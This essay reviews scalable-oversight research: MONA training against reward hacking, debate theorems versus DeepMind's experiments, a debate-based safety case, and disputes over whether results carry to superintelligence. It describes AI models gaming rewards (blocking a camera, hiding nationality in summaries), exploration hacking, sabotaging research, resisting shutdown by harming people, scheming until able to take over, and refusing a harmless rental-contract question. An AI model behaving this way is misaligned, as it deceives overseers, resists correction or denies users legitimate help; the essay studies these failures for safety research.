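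The reply is reasonable, but it shows that MONA can remove a bad habit only if the overseer prefers honest steps at least slightly. If the overseer rates the set-up for a hack exactly as highly as honest work, MONA does not teach the agent to avoid it, and the agent falls back on its existing habits. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always hacked, and MONA training removed the behaviour. But the approval in that experiment was calculated exactly from the intended behaviour, which made it far better than any human overseer could provide.

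### What the incentive argument proves

Farquhar and colleagues state their argument as a theorem about a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control some quantity only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward. MONA does not train the action to maximise later rewards, so paths to those rewards create no incentive.

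The proof takes only a few lines and holds no matter how ingenious the hack is or how little the overseer notices, so in this respect it resembles a worst-case guarantee. But the theorem describes what the training objective rewards, not what the trained agent will do, and an appendix to the paper is titled "No Guarantees". A hack might still occur because its first step happens to earn high approval by itself. A model might also have acquired a goal of its own and prepare a hack to serve it, even though training does not reward this.

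MONA therefore has more theoretical support than the rater study but less than debate under ideal conditions, where the theorems cover the verdict itself. Jain and colleagues offer no general argument that quotations must help or that people must outperform an unsure AI. They measured both effects, and the benefit of quotations had disappeared by their final round. Results from a new group of raters could overturn their advice on how to present evidence. MONA's theorem would still hold if an experiment failed, and the failure would show that removing the incentive was not enough.

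The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book. A person reads the first paragraph, pictures the finished book and approves, without realising that it will turn into propaganda for AI. Training then rewards a harmful long-term plan because the person's forecast was wrong. MONA's designers accept that it does nothing about single-step hacks and recommend combining it with better oversight. Debate could help, with one AI pointing out where the paragraph is leading.

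Developers must also keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it cannot do unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, unchanging model, let it decide on the loan and used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent soon learned once again to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the other model responded to it. A prediction market could fail this way too. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

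This rules out some convenient ways of producing feedback automatically from results, so developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the simplest MONA environment, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect another point. In the data that DeepMind's team released, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this hack 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with exact approval never led to it, and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time.

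When a trained model supplied the approval, Heath's best run also showed no hacking, but the agent did what it should only 11.9 per cent of the time, and most of the time it failed at the task. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might help a lot. For now, the hacking rate of zero means little because the agent had hardly learned anything.

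### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a brilliant strategy, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, if its overseer cannot recognise it as promising. Giving up such strategies would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is faulty, a surprising strategy that scores well may be either brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

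The loss depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval matched the future rewards of the best possible strategy, MONA would find that strategy. If it matched the future rewards an expert would earn, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. It could do better, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Both results assume perfect training and an overseer with exact forecasts.

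Nobody has measured how much performance MONA loses on ordinary tasks. The researchers designed their environments so that hacking would be rewarded, which makes MONA look good by comparison. When a reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen this way, Shah replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work with language models. Most of the team had since moved on to other projects.

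In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They expect this to change as systems become more capable, and suggest that developers assume some hacks will go unnoticed once models seem able to copy themselves. The suggestion is sensible, but a company would have to accept weaker performance before it can see the problem. Undetected hacks will not show up in the company's own measurements, and an agent trained in the ordinary way will usually score better.

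## Do the theorems apply to the models that were trained?

None of the theorems about debate applies as it stands to the game DeepMind's models played in training. In the 2026 experiment, Alice solved a maths problem, Bob wrote a short critique, and in some runs Alice replied once. The theorems concern games with different rules, stronger players and judges who make no systematic mistakes. Kenton and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They cite the 2018 debate paper but none of the later theorems, although Brown-Cohen, who led the work on those theorems, is a co-author.

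### The assumptions and the experiment

| | What the proofs assume | What DeepMind built or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Alice writes out every step, or splits her claim while Bob challenges the parts or gives them probabilities | A solution, a critique of at most 150 words and at most one reply |
| Judge's task | Settle one small disputed claim | Decide whether Alice's final answer is correct |
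| Judge's reading | A tiny part of the argument | The whole exchange |
| Judge's errors | None, or random disagreement among raters | Repeated mistakes that the players learned to exploit |
| Players | Perfect play, or a best reply to the opponent | One model trained in both roles until progress levelled off |
| Arguments | Written out in full, or stable | Contest maths, where one wrong step can ruin a solution |

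The 2018 theorem comes closest to applying. It covers games with only two statements, in which Alice wins if there is a solution that would convince the judge whatever critique Bob makes. But it assumes perfect players and an error-free judge, and DeepMind had neither.

The most important difference is in the judge's task. A single false step settles a doubly-efficient debate, but DeepMind's judge might still have to solve the whole problem to rule on the final answer. It could often do so, since it solved two thirds of such problems alone. A person overseeing work far beyond their own ability could not solve the problem themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether debate saves the judge effort in the way the theorems describe.

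DeepMind could have asked the judge to rule on the disputed step instead. But Alice would then have lost whenever a correct answer contained a harmless mistake. The researchers also had reference answers only for the final results, so they could not have measured how often the judge was right about a step.

It is harder to establish whether the players came close to optimal play. Kenton and colleagues compared saved versions of the players and found that neither improved consistently after a while, and that there were no clear cycles of players returning to old strategies. This suggests that training had settled down, but it does not rule out a much better strategy that neither player ever tried.

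DeepMind also trained Bob less than Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover-estimator debate, where they call for several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. Half of DeepMind's examples trained Bob when the debate had no reply, and a third did when Alice replied, because she then had two of the three turns.

Maths is also an awkward subject for testing the prover-estimator theorem, since a proof usually depends on every step and so is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that the relevant problems fall into two groups. Debaters would prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If that division is right, DeepMind chose a subject that makes accuracy easy to measure but belongs to the group meant for Lean. A better test would use questions such as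 whether most studies support a treatment, if researchers could find enough such questions with reliable answers.

DeepMind's simpler game does have a practical advantage, because every debate ends with a verdict on the whole answer, so the model can learn from each one. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play shrinks with each split. With a sensitivity of 4 and three splits, training needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to get a useful signal. Choosing at random among nine sub-claims at each level would take about 9³, or 729.

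### What a complete argument would have to show

The UK AI Security Institute has worked out how theorems and experiments could fit into one argument for safety. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. They want to show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. Their argument has four key claims:

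1. Training has taught the system to play debate well. It is close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To support the claim about good play, a developer would need a proof that efficient players can reach the equilibrium, signs that training has converged, and a reason to believe that no better strategy remains. DeepMind's levelling-off results are evidence of convergence. The remaining worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, a debater might never use a good counter-argument, to keep people from learning about it.

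Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward barely falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. DeepMind did train Bob against a frozen Alice, but the result cannot serve as this test because that Alice had not been through debate training and Bob's reward depended on the correct answers.

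To support the claim about wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counter-argument to its end and asks a human about each one. Running it would take more resources than anyone has. The developer has to prove that the real protocol reaches nearly the same answers as the exhaustive debate, and then argue that it would usually find the truth if it were run.

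A theorem can do the first job, and the sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, for this. The version published a month later contained the error in the definition of stability, and the correction took another year. A developer who had built a safety case on the original theorem would have had to withdraw part of the case. The mathematics can be repaired, as it was here, but developers need to state how much a safety case depends on any one proof.

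A theorem cannot show that the exhaustive debate finds the truth. Some true claims may rest on experience that nobody can turn into an argument, and Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely in AI research, where much depends on taste. A false claim could also survive if a debater used one word with different meanings in different branches, as with the iceberg in OpenAI's experiments. Cross-examination catches this but prover-estimator debate does not, so Buhl and colleagues hope for a protocol that combines the two. They offer no evidence that small errors would leave the exhaustive debate's answers unchanged, and they expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure.

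To keep the error rate from rising during deployment, the developer would continue debate training throughout. Every answer and action would go through debate, and regular updates would correct the model if its behaviour began to drift. The developer would have to show that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model. DeepMind's experiment ended with training, so it provides no evidence about this.

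### Why the stakes must be low

Continued training corrects errors only after the system has made them. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions between updates can do little damage. Their agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separate copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and would need a similar safety case.

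The developer must next estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a paper. Suppose it takes ten, a run consists of 1,000 actions, and 0.1 per cent of actions are bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1 per cent, but it would sabotage every tenth paper. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error could be as harmful as possible, so the developer needs a limit on how errors cluster within a run as well as on their average rate.

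Part of the protection comes from a final check, in which a version of the model trained for the purpose debates the finished paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This may not catch a paper that is true but misleading. Holland and colleagues make the same point about debate in general, since a debater who must reach the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present and in what order.

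Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques do not make this a strong argument. The restriction to low stakes also excludes many of the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems. They suggest two ways to extend it: the system could debate many candidate actions before taking any, and methods developed against exploration hacking might also reveal situations in which a model would behave differently after training. The sketch is most useful for showing which evidence a developer lacks. More runs like DeepMind's would help with convergence, but measuring human error requires human judges, and training runs would not limit the damage an agent could do in deployment.

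### How much the judge has to read

Some recent theoretical work addresses how much a judge must read, which matters to experimenters. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the earlier ones. The definition does not limit the transcript's length.

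Their main theorem, for inputs of *n* bits, is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }

DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the question *f*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE where the algorithm also receives a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not on its content. So a judge who reads a logarithmic number of bits can settle exactly the questions that an efficient debate can settle.

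The proof that so few bits are enough starts with an ordinary debate and a judge who reads all of it. Alice then adds the result of every elementary operation in the judge's computation. Bob points to an operation she got wrong, and a new judge checks only that one. If the old judge's computation had *m* operations, the new judge needs to read log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

The other direction follows from a counting argument. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads *l* bits can consult fewer than 2ˡ different places across all possible debates. If *l* grows only logarithmically, the number of places is polynomial, and the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript. The same count shows that a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. Letting the judge choose where to look at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum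 by at most three bits.

These bounds are hard to apply to a real judge. If a language model performs 10¹⁶ elementary operations to judge one debate, the formula gives only 57 bits, but Alice would have to write out 10¹⁶ results before Bob could choose one. When the judge is a person, nobody can write the computation down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and questions of human value among their open problems.

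A count of bits is also a poor measure of a person's time. Reading off one digit takes a second, but a lawyer may need a day to answer "is this clause enforceable?", even though the answer is a single bit. The theorem shows that the number of such questions can stay small, but it does not show that each one will be easy to answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic growth. DeepMind's training runs can't be used to test this, because the judge read everything. An experimenter could show the judge only the disputed step and the few lines it depends on, then test whether the verdicts stay accurate as the solutions get longer, though this would require a judge that rules on individual steps.

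### Learning what the judge will accept

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026 by four learning theorists, makes a more basic criticism of the earlier theorems. Those theorems are mostly about whether an honest debater has a winning strategy when both sides know how the judge decides. But debate is a training method, and models in training have to discover what convinces the judge, so a winning strategy is useful only if they find it.

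The four researchers also doubt that computing power is the advantage that matters. They argue that when an AI system outperforms people on a hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the world, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did with proteins. They therefore think a theory of oversight should centre on learning.

Debate is modelled as a series of rounds. In each round, Alice answers a new question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is the total number of wrong answers Alice gives.

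One of their examples shows how a sensible-looking objective can fail. The same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice has two possible arguments, one sound and one empty. The judge always reaches the right verdict when she uses the sound argument, but repeats what Bob says when she uses the empty one. Alice knows neither the right answer nor which argument is sound, so she starts with a random combination of answer and argument and switches when she loses.

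If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. The judge then approves, so she never has a reason to change. Over 1,000 rounds, she therefore gives at least 250 wrong answers on average. If Bob always contradicts her, she soon runs out of losing combinations of answer and argument, and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

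Bob might agree with Alice because of how the theory defines his goal. If he only has to minimise his worst-case losses, all his strategies are equally good, since in the worst case Alice finds the sound argument at once and wins every round. The researchers propose that debaters minimise regret instead, which for Bob means counting only the rounds he could have won. This is a useful correction to the theory, but the model DeepMind trained as Bob did not need it, because its reward rose whenever an attack worked and it learned to attack almost everything.

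Competition can be the wrong choice even when regret is the objective. The researchers construct a class of problems on which opposing debaters may be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. For cooperating debaters in general, they define a number called the debate learning dimension and prove that it equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee without using randomness.

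They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth from the start, and developers turn to debate because they do not know how to give a model that goal.

Their result on faulty judges is more worrying. If the judge gives a wrong verdict in *k* rounds and the debate learning dimension is *d*, then for some classes of problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the number of mistakes stays close to *k*. With a million rounds, 10,000 wrong verdicts and a dimension of 20, an ordinary learner would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. The debaters could be wrong on the order of 20 per cent of the time, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

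The researchers built those classes of problems to be difficult, so real tasks may be easier. In another respect, the theoretical model is too favourable to debate, because it sets a limit in advance on the number of wrong verdicts. In DeepMind's baseline, the judge made more of them as Alice learned how to cause them.

### Mistakes that judges share

Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict corrects random errors. But if most readers misread the same argument, adding more readers will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

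There is good reason to expect shared mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment, planned for 400 people, that tests four ways of swaying a judge: anchoring on an early figure, technical jargon, fallacies that readers overlook, and length. Each person judges one debate, and the researchers compare verdicts on debates with and without the bias. DeepMind's critic found the bias towards length without anyone pointing it out.

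*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that allows for these errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. Bob may overrule the human answer on any questions he likes, up to that share, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after he does so.

In the earlier example, 66 of 99 papers support Alice. If Bob may overrule a tenth of the answers about these papers, he can change nine, but he needs to change 17 to overturn the majority, so Alice still wins. But if an argument has 100 necessary steps, he can defeat it by changing one. Debate can therefore tolerate human error only if the argument is robust in the same way that prover-estimator debate requires.

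A less obvious problem is which questions to count. If the limit applies to the questions people ordinarily meet, and the 99 papers are among a million of those, Bob can overrule every answer about the papers and still have overruled only about 0.01 per cent of the total. Debaters could exploit the same limit by steering the judge towards the rare questions that people get wrong. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

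Such an assumption can fail badly, as it did with DeepMind's model judge. When critiques could be any length, the judge rejected nearly all of Alice's solutions, including the correct ones. An error rate measured on ordinary solutions would not have revealed this problem.

The protocol also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In addition, someone has to decide how much error it should tolerate. One suggestion in the discussion of Irving's post is to raise the limit until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would base the limit on whether the system can still do useful work, but developers still wouldn't know how often people are wrong.

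Shared mistakes are a particular danger in the setting Buhl and colleagues chose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-written safety research will contain undetected systematic errors, because training leaves mainly the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that debate may fail here because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate is vulnerable to this objection because the most natural source of stability is many independent pieces of evidence.

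### What each side has taken from the other

The experiments took their basic design from theory. DeepMind chose debate largely for its theoretical properties, and the debaters, Alice and Bob, competed for the same reward, as in the proofs. DeepMind's game also gave them unequal roles, as the prover-estimator paper recommends, with one proposing an answer and the other looking for faults.

Theory also suggests that a weaker judge needs more rounds, because each round lets a judge of fixed ability settle harder questions. DeepMind's results fit this prediction, since the reply helped the weakened judge and made no difference to the standard one. But Kenton and colleagues expected this for a more informal reason, which was that extra turns bring in more of the stronger model's ability. The prediction held even though the players mostly blustered instead of carefully narrowing the dispute in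 the way the theorems describe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also make a suggestion that would be fairly easy to try, which is to have both models read an argument step by step and estimate how likely each step is to be true. Developers could read these estimates from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. In one of its prompts, DeepMind already gave Bob a role close to the estimator's. If he could not find a mistake, he was to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. But he had no way to say how doubtful that part was, and his reward did not depend on judging this accurately.

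Experiments have changed the theory before. People debating physics problems in OpenAI's experiments discovered obfuscated arguments, and prover-estimator debate followed as a response five years later. DeepMind's training runs have revealed two new problems. Critics learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and a critic that can recognise a wrong solution may still be slow to learn how to convince the judge that it is wrong.

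The second problem, that a judge may be stubborn or inconsistent, is harder to fit into the existing proofs, which assume that the judge will see who is right once a dispute is small enough. To prove a theorem about such a judge, researchers would have to model persuasion as taking effort and sometimes failing, and establish when the judge is easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood.

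## What do theory-first and experiment-first researchers object to?

Some researchers put theory first because they doubt that results on today's models will hold for much stronger ones. Others think researchers learn more from aligning current models than from proving theorems about ideal debaters. DeepMind's programme is open to both criticisms, and the balance of its work has shifted since 2024.

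### Why today's results may not carry over

A commenter on DeepMind's April 2025 announcement raised the theory-first objection, saying that no study of current systems could convince them that debate would keep working up to superintelligence. Even if experiments showed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, the commenter would not expect this to last.

Geoffrey Irving, who first proposed debate, gave a fuller argument in June 2026, when Tom Reed interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It has three premises:

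1. Developers have no data on systems that are broadly stronger than people.
2. Behaviour may change abruptly once people can no longer supervise what a model does. Irving calls this a phase shift.
3. Some of the failures he expects do not yet appear in today's models, so ordinary experiments will miss them.

Hardly anyone disputes the lack of data. The superhuman results in mathematics do not fill the gap, because a computer can check them.

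Irving's best example of a phase shift comes from Go. If a program trains against an opponent of fixed strength, it eventually learns moves that beat only that opponent and loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, formerly a strong amateur, says his own game got worse in the same way when he played too many weak opponents. A judge who can't follow a superhuman argument is in the position of the weak opponent.

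The example supports the claim that training against a weak standard fails, but not that it fails suddenly. In DeepMind's maths experiment, the judge became less reliable as training went on, and adding a critic slowed the decline. Developers who had the correct answers could have seen the decline as it happened.

Irving also recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that a more capable model would not make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, had just refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. These are only anecdotes, but they count against assuming that good behaviour will carry over to new situations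 by itself.

The premise about hidden failures has the most support. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater has to sustain a long chain of claims, and Irving says that today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial reasoning. This fits the experiments in which extra rounds of debate did not make judges more accurate. People, by contrast, can argue for hours. In an online comment, Irving added that the scalable oversight experiments since OpenAI's debates between people have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. An experiment whose debaters could not have produced such arguments gives no evidence that the protocol prevents them.

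Present experiments can still be useful. OpenAI discovered obfuscated arguments by watching people debate physics, without any superhuman debater. Irving draws a weaker conclusion than the reader did. He describes three ways to study future systems in advance: train the strongest models available, design small experiments around an obstacle that should appear later, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. He objects that AI companies rely mainly on the first.

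The objection still holds in one respect, because an experiment today can show that a protocol fails but not that it will keep working. Theory has a similar weakness, since a mathematical model of a superintelligent debater may leave out something that matters. Irving says that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works even for a toy model of an AI that relies on superhuman heuristics, meaning rules of thumb it cannot fully explain. Such an AI might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, so a false claim could win without either debater knowing how to refute it. The prover-estimator theorem, which Irving co-wrote, avoids this case by assuming that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim.

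### Does debate assume honest debaters?

The reader of DeepMind's announcement also objected that amplified oversight seemed to assume alignment from the start, because somebody would have to give the debaters the goal of finding the truth.

One of the plan's authors replied that the debaters only have to aim to win. The theorems show, roughly, that honesty is always a winning strategy if the models are capable enough. The author conceded that this is often weaker than showing that honesty is the only winning strategy, and that training may not find the behaviour the theorems describe. The first concession matters because a debater can win with correct verdicts while using the debate to pass on unrelated information, as Holland and colleagues showed.

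The judge needs to care about the truth. That is reasonable to assume of a person, but DeepMind also suggests using the previous generation of AI as the judge. The reader expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one that judged it, and probably worse. The author thought alignment could improve or worsen, since a stronger model is also better at finding inputs on which its successor would misbehave. Neither offered data, and there is probably no general answer, because the result depends on whether the stronger model finds errors faster than it passes on its own.

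The reader also worried that a capable system would fool the AI judges that DeepMind wants to use for easy cases. The author agreed that this danger was worth watching, but pointed out that people can always ask what happens if a method fails and the later defences fail too. The author was not trying to satisfy that kind of criticism, and a worst-case theorist such as Christiano would disagree with DeepMind on this point.

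### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state a belief, while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, or any much like them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed what Irving's new research organisation could achieve, and then scalable oversight.

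Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published the general case for his pessimism a year earlier, in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals and very likely the wrong ones. They conclude that building one with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction, and they call for governments to prevent it.

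Their example of fast progress, Go, raises a difficulty for amplified oversight. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. DeepMind expects people assisted by one generation of AI to oversee a next generation that is only moderately stronger. If other abilities develop as Go did, there may be very few generations between AI that loses to the weakest professionals and AI that beats the best. Mathematics has arguably followed this pattern, but progress may be slower on tasks that, unlike Go and mathematics, lack clear rules for what counts as success.

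Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years and thinks the right time to slow down is now. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks research could still make a real difference in the time left. He hopes that training has what he calls a basin of attraction. A model that already behaves well enough would then help supervise its own further training, which would make it behave better still. Small errors would correct themselves, and developers would not have to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely. Irving thinks they will fail if they do need that precision.

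Scalable oversight matters a great deal if such a basin exists, because it helps keep the training signal accurate enough for the model to stay inside. If training instead leads to wrong goals from almost any starting point, a somewhat more accurate judge will not prevent that. No experiment or theorem about debate has settled which is true.

Irving uses the example of Robert Moses to explain why an opponent can help. Moses, a New York official, drafted state bills with clauses that gave him more power, and legislators noticed them only after passing the bills. An equally skilled rival could have pointed them out before the vote. The comparison works well for a flaw contained in one clause, but an obfuscated argument would be like a bill whose harm came from thousands of clauses together, where even the rival could not say which one to strike out.

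### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah addressed the worry about superintelligence in another online discussion, speaking for himself and not necessarily for DeepMind. Asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence, he said that to the extent he had one, it was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks and working out how to address them. He thinks the defences in the 2025 plan could scale to superintelligence, but he expects problems that nobody has foreseen.

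A common objection to this way of working is that humanity gets only one try. Shah agrees that at some point a method that works on AIs that cannot take over has to work on AIs that can, and that developers must have dealt with the problems by then. But he regards this step as much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a recent DeepMind model when he wrote, to superintelligence.

Suppose, for example, that today's models are generation 4, generation 8 is the first that could take over, and generation 12 is superintelligent. The reader of DeepMind's announcement doubted that results from generation 4 would hold for generation 12. Shah only needs results from generation 7 to hold for generation 8, and he can revise the method several times before generation 8.

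This is a good answer to the claim that no experiment today can show that debate will work. DeepMind needs today's experiments only to improve the next round, and a developer who keeps testing will eventually have evidence from models much closer to the dangerous ones.

However, the developer has to recognise generation 7 when it arrives, and researchers disagree about the signs. According to Reed, Shah once said he was less worried about misalignment partly because companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or a month. Taking over the world would take longer, so training would not teach it. Irving calls this argument completely wrong. A model could write a plan that takes years to carry out, divide it into tasks that each take less than a week, and correct its errors as it goes. Irving seems right, since people also carry out long projects one short task at a time. The length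 of the training tasks is therefore a poor guide to when takeover becomes possible.

There may also be little time for revisions. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless something slows development. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, which is close to what DeepMind wants from amplified oversight in its 2025 plan. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

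A more basic difficulty is that a small increase in ability could bring a large change in behaviour. Irving notes that current models cheat in minor ways to earn reward, and he sees no strong reason why such a model would start behaving well once it discovered that it could carry out a much bigger plan. A scheming model might behave perfectly up to generation 7 because it had nothing to gain from doing otherwise. Shah agrees that the evidence so far should not make anyone much less worried about scheming, because current AIs are not capable enough for that evidence to mean much.

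Every generation after generation 8 could also take over, so the method has to keep working. Another participant in the discussion argued that this requires either that today's best methods work however capable the models become, or that people keep inventing new methods fast enough, even while AI does most of the research. Shah seems to hope for some of each, with AI systems helping as newly hired researchers would.

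His reply therefore works better for some failures than for others. If judges make more mistakes as the debaters improve, developers should notice this early, provided that they test on tasks with known answers. If obfuscated arguments become common once debaters can sustain long exchanges, generation 7 should produce some that experimenters can look for. The reply gives much less protection against a model that hides its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Debate has always been a weak defence against such models, and the 2025 plan leaves hidden goals mostly to its other methods.

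### The case for working on current models

Experiment-first researchers start by objecting that the debaters in the theorems are unlike any that exist. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) made this point about their own field in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their DeepMind team's recent work. They wrote that it does not matter whether an optimal AI could refute lies if the AI systems people train in practice cannot.

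They also reported a failed prediction. Theory suggested that when debaters can read a text and the judge cannot, a debate should be about as useful to the judge as the text itself, or even more useful. In the 2024 experiments, debate was significantly less useful. The researchers thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the judges were bad at evaluating them. If so, the theorem was correct but assumed a kind of judge they did not have, and it did not show how to build one.

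Irving draws on his background in physics to answer the general complaint about idealisation. Engineers can calculate whether a steel beam will hold without modelling its atoms, and a theory of alignment might similarly describe how a model combines explicit reasoning with heuristics while leaving out the details of the network. This hope is reasonable, but engineers trust their theory of beams because they have tested it on a great many beams, and the theorems about debate have no comparable record of testing.

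Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes the positive case for current models in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues from what happened in 2025, when companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and does not discuss theorems. Early results alarmed him. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, which he now says did not age well.

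Anthropic measured the problem with automated auditing. One AI system receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another then grades the exchange. By this measure, Claude models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Leike says simple fixes were very effective. For example, to stop models from harming people to avoid being shut down, his colleagues added some demonstrations, training prompts and artificial data for the reward model, and the behaviour fell to almost zero.

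Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect, and models may behave better when they suspect a test. His team found and removed a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less, so he thinks suspecting a test explains only a small part of the improvement. That is decent evidence about one model, but Irving points out that companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking and their released models still do it.

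Leike concedes much of the theory-first argument. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once people can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His colleague at Anthropic, evhub (2025), similarly finds most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

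### Little progress on fuzzy tasks

Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. This is the most important part of his essay for amplified oversight. The team is not sure why progress was slow, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason bring no gain.

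Leike does not describe the methods his team tried, so this is not direct evidence against debate. If the guess is right, the poor result may be due to the test tasks, and a fuzzy task that required long reasoning might give a better one. Researchers would then need tasks hard enough to require reasoning but with labels they can still trust. DeepMind avoided this problem by choosing maths for its training experiment. Its success there is compatible with Anthropic's lack of success on fuzzy tasks. Together, the two results suggest that nobody has yet shown oversight methods working where they are most needed.

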